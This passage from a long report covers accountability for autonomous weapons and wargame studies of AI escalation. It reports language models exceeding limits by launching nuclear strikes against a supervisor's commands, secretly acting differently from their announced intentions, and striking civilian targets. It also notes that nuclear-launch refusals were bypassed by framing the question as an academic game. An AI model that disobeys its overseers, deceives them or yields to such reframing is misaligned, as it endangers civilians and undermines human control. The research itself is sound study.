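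The colonel still has command responsibility for the people under him. If the lieutenant launched recklessly over a crowded road, and recklessness is enough for a crime, the colonel could be liable for failing to stop or punish her. Prosecutors would first have to prove her guilt.

### The programmer and the gap in time

A programmer who secretly trained the software to attack buses would be guilty of a crime, and the lieutenant might be innocent. If the programmer had no such plan, prosecutors would have to show that he or she foresaw the attack, or at least the risk of it, and they would face the same dispute over recklessness. Programmers could say they could not predict how the software would behave in combat. Many people may have worked on it, and Human Rights Watch expects programmers and operators to blame each other. But courts often decide between people who blame each other, so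 this alone should not defeat a prosecution.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when the decisions are spread over time. Suppose the programmer finished the software two years before the war, a minister approved the munition in March, the company updated its software in May, and the lieutenant launched it in July. The programmer, the minister and the company could each say that someone else's later decision caused the deaths. Bo explains that courts often handle such gaps by asking whether a later event broke the chain of causation, and whether the person who acted first could have foreseen the result. She warns that some AI systems are so opaque that this test may be impossible to apply.

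Malik and colleagues call the delay between authorising a system and its attack "temporal displacement". They write about autonomous cyber weapons, which may act long after anyone last made a decision about them, and argue that the delay lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. In the bus case, the minister could say that he approved the March version, while the lieutenant could say that she relied on his approval. Judging the minister on what he knew in March helps only if someone recorded what the test engineers had told him.

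For cyber weapons, Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The committee could then question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the system. This would record what officials claimed to know before they learned the operation's outcome. But Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. They also know of no direct test of their claim that closed questioning would discourage officials from filing empty reports.

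A similar question arises about the officials who approve weapons. A 1977 treaty on the law of war requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. If the reviewers passed the munition without testing it on buses, they may have contributed more to the deaths than the lieutenant did. Bo leaves open whether they could be criminally liable. Geoffrey Corn, an American lawyer, has proposed a "procurement responsibility" for officials who buy a weapon despite failures they should have foreseen. This would cover the people with access to the test results, but it is another form of liability for negligence and faces the same objections.

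### Suing the manufacturer

The passengers' families could sue the company that built the munition without proving a crime, under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defects in what they sell. Human Rights Watch examined American law as it stood in 2015, reasoning that victims who could not win in such a plaintiff-friendly country would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

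The families would first have to overcome the company's immunity. American courts protect a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company told the government about any dangers that only the company knew of. The company would therefore be better protected if the army had helped to design the munition. The protection is weaker if officials approved the design without seriously reviewing it or bought an off-the-shelf product.

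A second rule bars claims that arise from combat, and it would probably defeat the families' claims even if the company had designed the munition on its own. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the rule protected the United States and the manufacturer of the air-defence system from suits by the victims' relatives. In another case, it protected the maker of a missile that had hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border.

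If the families got past both rules, they would still have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect means the product departed from its design. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that they were defective. Human Rights Watch argues that this inference is harder to make for a weapon, since the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths and the killing of a civilian therefore doesn't prove a malfunction.

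That argument is weaker in the bus case, because the munition selected the bus as its target instead of hitting it by accident during an attack on a tank. The manufacturer would have a better defence if its contract allowed the software to mistake two buses in 100 for troop carriers, because a munition that made such a mistake would have met its specification. The tolerable failure rate that Simpson and Müller would use to assign responsibility could therefore protect the manufacturer.

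The families could also claim that the munition's design was defective. One American test would require them to show that the munition was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, but courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test. Another test would require them to show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer design. For that, they would need expensive experts and probably access to software that the government could declare secret. The company could argue that the munition made its own side's soldiers safer, although Human Rights Watch objects that the law of war is concerned with protecting civilians.

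### Suing the state, and holding it responsible

The families would find it no easier to sue the army. The United States allows some claims against its government, but Human Rights Watch identifies three exceptions that would probably block their claim. They cover wartime combat, harm in a foreign country, and policy choices, which may include the choice of weapon. In Britain, the Supreme Court has let families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, but it preserved immunity for high-level policy and for decisions in the heat of battle.

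These rules determine whether victims can sue in a national court, not whether the state has broken international law. Human Rights Watch, which is pessimistic about almost every other route to accountability, accepts that lawyers could relatively easily assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon.

Malik and colleagues agree, because an army is an organ of the state and its conduct counts as the state's own. A much stricter test applies when a state works through an outside group, such as a rebel force. In a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that even financing, organising and equipping such a group, and choosing its targets, was not enough to make the group's acts those of the state. Lawyers who apply this test to a state's own weapon make it seem harder than it is to attribute what the weapon does to the state.

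For the state to be responsible for an act attributed to it, the state must also have broken a rule. If the army tested the munition poorly or launched it without checking the road, it probably failed to take feasible precautions. If it did everything feasible and the bus was still hit, it may not have broken any rule. In a later article also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable under international law for harm that is lawful and unintended, however badly civilians suffer.

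Even when there is a breach, the families usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim, and a weak or hostile government might not do so. Iran pursued one for the relatives of Flight 655's passengers.

### War torts and the price of harm

Crootof's first article on war torts began from criminal law's failure to deal with accidents. The published version of *War Torts* gives examples of autonomous weapons sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or shooting down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks it would be wrong to convict a person in such cases, but that someone should still be liable.

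She borrows her answer from tort law, the civil law under which people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Courts developed much of modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways accidentally injured many people. Under her proposal, the state would pay for serious violations committed by its autonomous weapons, and nobody would have to prove an individual's guilt. People who acted intentionally or recklessly could still be prosecuted. In the bus case, the families could receive compensation without finding out which officer knew what, and without the lieutenant being convicted of a crime.

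In 2022 Crootof extended the idea beyond autonomous weapons to civilian harm from any weapon, even when the attack was lawful. The change removes an awkward feature of the original proposal, under which a family's right to payment might depend on whether a computer or a pilot had mistaken the bus for a troop carrier.

Human Rights Watch considered and rejected a similar system, in which victims would need to prove only that the weapon had harmed them. Governments use such no-fault schemes for vaccines because they want people to keep using a valuable product that occasionally causes harm, and Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons don't deserve this help. It also doubts that many governments would agree to such a scheme. More fundamentally, it objects that compensation neither deters nor assigns moral blame, and accountability requires both.

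The money could even become a price for harm. Legal scholars sometimes say that tort law puts a price on conduct, while criminal law prohibits it. A rich state might decide that it could afford to pay for the deaths. The United States sometimes offered families in Iraq and Afghanistan $2,500 per victim as an expression of sympathy. At that rate, the deaths of the 23 passengers would cost a state $57,500, which would hardly affect its choice of weapon.

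Much higher compensation could have the opposite effect. If each death cost the state millions, the army would have a reason to improve the software, report its faults and keep the munition away from bus routes. Criminal law gives it little financial reason to do so when nobody is guilty. But the money would come from the defence budget or from taxpayers, so the officers who took the risk might face no consequences. War torts would compensate the families and could give them official recognition of the wrong, but would not provide what Sparrow thought relatives were owed, a person who accepts responsibility for the deaths.

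### When the nearest person takes the blame

These obstacles make it likely that nobody will be held responsible for what happened to the bus, but the wrong person could also be blamed. The lieutenant could become a moral crumple zone, the term Longo borrowed for an operator who takes the blame for a wider system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains the idea through accidents in which the operators had only limited control.

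Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse.

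Newspapers reported human error as the cause. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this account drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from the managers, who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters and allowed workers to cut corners when testing valves.

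She finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled, and the pilots could have recovered. But the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and sounded again when a pilot began to correct it, so the right action seemed wrong to him.

Elish chose these civilian accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. In the military record, the opposite has been more common. The army did not punish the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges over Kunduz. But an army that wanted to show it had dealt with an embarrassing attack might find a lieutenant easier to punish than a procurement office or a company.

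A safeguard could increase that danger. Suppose that after the first bus is hit, the army gives the lieutenant a video feed and eight seconds to cancel each attack. She is watching 12 munitions at once when one dives at another bus, and she fails to stop it. The army can now say that a human was on the loop, and prosecutors can argue that she is guilty because she failed to act.

Bo expects more cases of this kind, because people who work with AI systems will increasingly supervise them. She also asks whether courts will wrongly hold operators responsible. A court could reduce that risk by asking whether the lieutenant had enough time and information to recognise the bus, and who decided that eight seconds was enough. If the lieutenant had neither, convicting her would only appear to close the accountability gap.

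Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that lawyers have paid too little attention to administrative accountability, meaning inquiries, non-criminal penalties and reforms inside the military or the wider government. An inquiry into the second bus would not need to prove intent. It could remove the colonel from command, reprimand the official who accepted the test results and order the army to give each lieutenant fewer munitions to watch. Dickinson also hopes that regular inquiries would build up a group of officials who take the law of war seriously.

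She accepts that this depends on whether the officials involved are willing. After Kunduz, the American military set the limits of its own inquiry. An inquiry into the bus could be limited in the same way unless someone outside the colonel's chain of command appointed the investigators and published their findings.

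## Speed and escalation in simulated crises, 2018 to 2026

In the bus case, only one side had autonomous weapons. If the other side had them too, its weapons might strike back within seconds, long before an inquiry could establish that the first strike was a mistake. Some researchers fear that such exchanges could escalate into a war that neither government chose. Others have used wargames, in which people or computers play the two sides of a conflict, to study whether AI makes escalation more likely.

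### The flash war argument

Military systems might react to each other so quickly that people would struggle to control the resulting conflict. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote *Army of None* (2018), calls such a conflict a "flash war". The name echoes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre points out that nobody can step in when trades take milliseconds.

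CNAS, the think tank where Scharre is director of studies, reported in 2021 that Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and American scholars of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to follow. Competition could make militaries feel they must hand control to machines, even though this would make a war harder to contain or end.

A flash war could happen only under certain conditions:

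- Both sides have let machines use force without a person approving each attack.
- Each side's machines respond to an attack with greater force.
- The machines can do serious damage before commanders understand what is happening and stop them.
- Nobody can pause both sides at once.

The damage machines can do in that time depends on the weapons. A cyberattack or a missile fired across a narrow strait can take effect almost at once, but an intercontinental missile leaves people much more time. A flash war is therefore most plausible between forces already close together.

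Stock exchanges can halt trading for both buyers and sellers. During the 2010 crash, an automatic rule stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. No authority can impose such a pause on two armies. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, quotes him asking how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds" and admitting that nobody has a good answer.

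Whether fighting between automated forces escalates depends on their rules for responding, and faster exchanges leave people less time to notice. Suppose two forces exchange blows every two seconds. If each blow is 20 per cent stronger than the one before, the fighting will be about 237 times as intense after a minute. At the same speed, it will have almost died out if each blow is 20 per cent weaker.

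Speed can also let a defender hold fire longer. Suppose a missile seems to be 60 seconds away. A crew that needs 40 seconds to decide, aim and fire can wait only 20 seconds for better information, while an automated battery that needs five seconds can wait 55. In that time, the battery might identify the supposed missile as a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot computer probably would have done with the Tornado. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space, similarly argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and keeping leaders better informed.

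Armies might not program their machines to wait before firing if they expected the first blow to destroy those machines, or if they wanted to frighten the enemy. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A threat is more believable if the machine will carry it out without further orders, but the player then has less chance to hold fire.

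The speed of the autonomous systems in RAND's wargame led to inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side acts deliberately without realising how provocative the other will find it. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. One exploratory game can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how often it would, or whether people would have done better without the machines.

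AI that only gives advice could also contribute to escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the worry that defence planners will rely on opaque and unreliable recommendations. James Johnson, a political scientist, argues that decision-support tools will be destabilising if they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Since 2024, researchers have tested such concerns by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries.

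### Language models playing against each other

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight and could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. They scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a peace negotiation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

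No model significantly reduced its escalation score over the 14 days in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. It took about one nuclear action per run, or 0.2 per cent of its total actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for using them, and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear.

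*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that produced similar results with 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

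| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield. The first column may overstate how often the models used them, because Payne's scale ranks the threat of a full nuclear attack above tactical use. The second column is also misleading for GPT-5.2. To simulate accidents, Payne's program sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive moves. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game.

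Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats did little to calm the other side, which de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is important evidence that a model can seem restrained in one test and dangerous in another. It is weaker evidence about the speed of combat, because the deadline was a final turn in the story, not a limit on how long the model had to make each decision. Different scenarios also had different deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story.

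Models chose nuclear strikes less often in a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. About half of the scenarios asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

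The results differ from Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which lasted nearly 16 turns on average. With a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on every turn, more than a quarter of such games would include at least one strike. Payne's models also had to respond to a hostile opponent and could see when they were losing, which may have led them to escalate further.

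Jensen and colleagues also found the models' answers inconsistent. They put each question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A commander who asked only once could easily mistake a chance result for considered advice.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose civilian targets, in breach of the rule of distinction. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5. A score measuring the models' tolerance for civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

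These experiments show that language models can be aggressive, unpredictable and careless about the law. But the experiments had no human players, so they don't show that people would have behaved better. Rivera and colleagues say humans tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but those people played different games.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with experience in the military, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in an imagined 2026 crisis in which many Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan.

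In the first move, the teams recommended when American forces could fire and how they could use a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. They then recommended a response. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and options. In each game, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then gave their decision. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games with each set-up.

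GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences, so the models may still have differed slightly from the experts on those actions.

| What Lamparth and colleagues compared | Expert teams | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire unless fired upon | Less often | More often, for all three |
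| Use the AI weapon for automated targeting | Less often | More often, for GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Increase arms production after the accident | Less often | More often, for all three |
| Change their advice when the AI weapon was less accurate | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Change their response when China was more hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Take aggressive action in the second move after de-escalating in the first | 65% | 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5, 86% for GPT-4o |

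The models were thus more willing than the experts to wait for the other side to shoot first, but two of them were also more willing to let an AI weapon do the targeting. The models' higher percentages in the last row suggest that their restraint was less likely to last. But the margins of error are wide, and GPT-4's result was close to the experts'.

Payne summarises this experiment as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but whether they seemed so depended on the model and how the researchers asked for a decision. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggression by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. When asked for a decision without a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both apparently less aggressive than the experts. Writing out a discussion first made them more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts'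 score. With longer discussions, GPT-4o scored above the experts.

Aggression is also different from carelessness, since a leader may have good reasons to threaten force and a passive leader may have ignored an obvious danger. Changing the weapon's accuracy came closest to testing how careful the advisers were, because careful advisers should place tighter limits on a weapon that often misses. Neither the experts nor the models changed their advice significantly when the accuracy changed.

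The discussions differed more clearly than the decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they must debate. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Disagreement can help a human staff catch mistakes, although one officer's warning did not save Flight 655. An army that replaced its staff with one of these models would lose that protection but still receive what looked like a record of a debate.

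The models were also early ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with business students at American universities. The students had played four simulations, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same briefings and lists of options, and the researchers rated each action's severity on a six-level scale.

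Both the students and the models escalated between the first and second rounds. The severity of the students' choices was near the middle of the models' range. In the first round, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students most often, choosing the same action a little over half the time, while Grok 4.1 did so a quarter of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each list of actions had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

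Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops. But the students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, while the published prompt asked the model to make both rounds of decisions for every country in a single answer. The models may have diverged from the students because they had less information, not because they reacted differently to the same events. The experiment is also weak evidence about professional judgement because the students were not military commanders.

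Neither comparison supports a general claim that AI is more reckless than people. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more restrained than experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. The students and newer models both became more aggressive as their crises continued. These results are no reason to think that AI would be safer either, because a model that matches people on average may still choose differently in a particular crisis.

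### How far a wargame resembles real command

A model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt (the instructions and background it receives). In a game about a crisis over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that language encouraging coercion made all eight models escalate more, while language stressing norms greatly reduced escalation. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, so some of the erratic behaviour in his games may have come from the instructions.

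Orders meant to reduce risk can also have unexpected effects. Lamparth and colleagues gave the models three priorities from the president: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. With these priorities, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have followed the president's ranking and given more weight to the first two priorities than to the third. Real commanders also receive conflicting orders, but the researchers didn't test how the experts would have behaved without these priorities.

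In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A test that uses such a game may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a real strike. The result also shows how easily someone could get around the refusals.

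The list of permitted actions can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation. The alternatives the models gave often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real commander can also ask for more intelligence, telephone an ally or wait an hour, but multiple-choice tests usually don't include these options.

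These experiments differ from real command mainly in that nobody in them could die or lose a career. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but a model has no family or reputation to protect. Human players in a wargame don't face real consequences either, so they may take risks that they would avoid if their own soldiers were in danger, or stay calm in a crisis that would frighten them in real life. A study that puts people and models in the same wargame therefore can't show how much the prospect of a court martial, or of killing someone, would change the human's decision.

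Armies are also more likely to use language models as advisers than as commanders. None of these experiments tested whether officers make better or worse decisions with a model's recommendation than without one. Jensen and colleagues list such tests as future work. Until researchers run them, the risk from automation bias in a crisis will be hard to estimate.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

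Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over other weapons. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

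In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over actions critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons or needed to carry it out. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should control the decision itself. A president could keep that commitment and still order a strike because software had wrongly reported an attack or left out a peaceful option.

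Petrov's case shows why the information behind a launch order matters as much as the order itself. If software had judged the satellite warning in his place, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to fire, but one fewer person could have questioned the alarm.

Other governments would also struggle to check whether a state was keeping its promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation, so an arms control agreement on such models could not realistically be enforced.

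## Are machines less accountable than soldiers? The dispute of 2023 to 2025

The people in the wargame experiments were neither frightened nor exhausted, and nobody could punish them for a bad decision. Comparing AI with people in real combat is harder, and scholars argued over how to do it in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who also advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, began the exchange with *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He predicted that autonomous weapons would eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, and denied that they would create a significantly larger accountability gap. Marta Bo and two other critics replied in 2025, and Heller answered them the same year.

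### The soldier critics have in mind

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and always does what he means to do. Arkin had already argued that emotion leads soldiers to break the law. Heller adds evidence from several decades of psychological research.

Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. Human Rights Watch thought a soldier would understand the scene, while a machine might identify two armed people and a third person running towards it. Heller asks what would happen if the soldier were a new recruit who hadn't slept for 36 hours and had recently watched a close friend die. In his version, the battle is hot and noisy, and the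 children are 15-year-old boys. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger or the game for an attack, or fire by reflex.

Heller cites many experiments to show that such errors are likely.

| People tested | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot operators | Judge whether aircraft on a screen were friendly, with some misleading information | They were more likely to rely on the misleading information if it came early |
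| American military cadets | Decide at a glance whether a man was holding a gun or a tool | They mistook more tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress |
| Students holding a gun or a ball | Identify what someone else was holding | Those holding a gun saw more guns |
| Police officers in a state of high anxiety | Decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering | They were wrong almost 20% of the time, nearly twice as often as calmer officers |
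| Norwegian cadets with severe sleep loss | Respond to an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants | 59% were willing to obey |
| US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs | Take mental tests during a harsh combat simulation | Their performance fell by more than it would from drunkenness or sedatives |

Experience may not help much. In another study, officers trained to defend ships against aircraft showed the same biases as novices. Heller also reports that warning people about their biases has little effect, and that telling them they will be held accountable improves their decisions somewhat but doesn't remove the bias. He uses this finding to show that militaries can't remove the problem through training. It also suggests that accountability makes people somewhat more careful, which is a reason to worry about weapons that weaken it.

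The experiments are good evidence that stress and expectation distort judgement, but none of those in the table tested a machine on the same task. Several also involved an armed person facing someone nearby, so they are weaker evidence about analysts who watch video from a safe distance.

### What the misidentification figures count

Heller also cites estimates from real wars. Gregory McNeal estimated that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Lawrence Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, estimated that it caused 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. *Beyond the Ban* (2022), an earlier article by Trabucco and Heller, reports that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost.

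These figures show that people often misidentify targets, but they are shares of the harm done, not error rates, and a share can be high even when errors are rare. Suppose one army kills ten civilians, seven of them through misidentification, while another kills 1,000, 500 of them through misidentification. The first army has the higher share, 70 per cent against 50, but is far less dangerous to civilians. To compare soldiers with a machine, researchers would also need to know how many attacks each carried out and how many of those hit the wrong people.

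### Where Heller thinks human understanding is needed

Heller accepts that a human would be better than a machine at recognising a game if the children's toy guns looked real and their mother shouted nothing as clear as "toy" or "play". He expects humans to have this advantage mainly when attackers must decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting.

Heller thinks most decisions about distinction are simpler because they legally depend on what people visibly do. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. An enemy who wants to surrender has to show it, for example by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Heller treats both as problems of recognising objects and behaviour, which machines could learn to do well.

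Heller concedes more on proportionality. Software can estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, but it would struggle to judge the military advantage and whether the harm was excessive. No formula easily compares a tank and its crew of four with a town's water supply. He replies that soldiers aren't good at this either, and that the problem hardly arises in some settings, such as an attack on a submarine far from civilians.

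Heller argues that having a person supervise the weapon doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor has the same weaknesses as a soldier and is also prone to automation bias. He favours what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification" over meaningful human control. Before the battle, people would choose a lawful class of targets and check that the weapon could attack those targets at least as well as soldiers would. They could do this calmly, with time to debate and consider alternatives.

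Calm conditions aren't always enough, since the planners of the Hawija strike had hours and used them to reach the estimate they needed. Certifying the weapon would require people willing to reject it, as well as time to examine it.

### When an accountability gap counts against a weapon

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible. But he argues that this accountability gap is a reason to prohibit them only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

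If an officer deliberately sends a weapon after civilians, Heller expects the machine's records to show the order or the programming. The number of people involved may even help prosecutors. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know that it couldn't tell the difference, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could then convict the programmer. As in the bus case, this works only if one person knew enough.

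The hardest case is an error that nobody foresaw. Heller replies that a soldier's honest mistake leaves the same accountability gap. If a drone operator kills mourners at a funeral because he believes they are Taliban fighters, neither he nor his commander is guilty of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent.

If someone committed a crime with an autonomous weapon, prosecutors might be able to convict the commander without identifying the culprit. Heller cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's ruling in the case of Naser Orić, which required only proof that the culprits belonged to a unit or group under the commander's control. He therefore thinks command responsibility would fail only because the weapon was autonomous in very few cases. For that to happen, the culprit would have to be unidentifiable and belong to a group outside any military or civilian chain of command.

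This comparison is convincing for criminal law, but it leaves out other forms of accountability. Nobody faced charges for the Kunduz hospital strike, yet the military suspended or reprimanded some of those involved. An army could also discipline an officer who launched a faulty autonomous weapon, or the official who approved it. If armies rarely did so, accountability would be weaker with machines than with soldiers, even if the number of criminal convictions stayed the same.

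### Bo's objection to the human standard

Bo agrees with Heller that human decisions are flawed and that killings in war often go unpunished, but she objects to treating this as normal. War crimes law mainly punishes intended harm, governments often lack the will to deal with unintended harm, and officials assume that a certain number of mistakes is inevitable. People could change all of this, so she thinks the debate about AI should prompt them to narrow the existing accountability gap.

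Her objection is persuasive as a demand on governments, but it doesn't settle whether they should use a particular weapon in the meantime. If an army must choose between a crew and a machine that makes half as many errors, refusing the machine won't make the crew more accountable. Heller's comparison is useful for that choice, but it isn't enough on its own, because an army whose soldiers were almost never held accountable could then adopt almost any weapon without widening the accountability gap.

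Bo also fears that AI could spread responsibility so widely that it effectively disappears.

She points out that there is no human error rate and no agreement on how many errors an autonomous weapon may make. She asks whether a 50 per cent error rate would make a weapon unlawful in itself, or if it would take 70 per cent. The meaning of accuracy is also open to dispute. A weapon that recognises every enemy tank may still attack ambulances, so testers also have to measure how well it recognises what it must not attack.

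### Errors that people and software make together

Bo's most important objection is that the choice between humans and machines is often a false one. Many armed forces plan to combine the two, and Britain has described human-machine teaming as its default approach. People choose the data, label it and decide what should make someone a target. The software then influences what other people notice and approve. Bo borrows the term "Minotaur warfighting" from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke for arrangements in which AI directs people.

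Suppose analysts decide that frequently changing phone numbers is a sign of militancy. The software correctly finds a man who does this, but he does it because he repairs phones for a living. An officer who trusts the software approves a strike that kills him. Investigators could criticise the analysts for choosing a bad sign and the officer for failing to question it, but they couldn't sensibly count the death as either a human error or a machine error.

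This matters for Heller's test, which compares two gaps and so requires knowing which deaths belong to each. Researchers could still compare a staff that uses the software with one that doesn't, but they would be testing the whole arrangement, including how much time the officer has and whether anyone rewards him for saying no. A weapon that does well when tested alone could do badly as part of such a team, or the reverse.

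Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He accepts that researchers need to study such teams, but adds that some states will simply replace soldiers with machines. He considers it an empirical question whether software helps or hampers the people who use it. He argues that automation bias is harmful only when the software is wrong, and that people may do damage by ignoring it when it is right. He concludes that humans should be in the loop when the weapons can't be trusted and out of the loop when they can.

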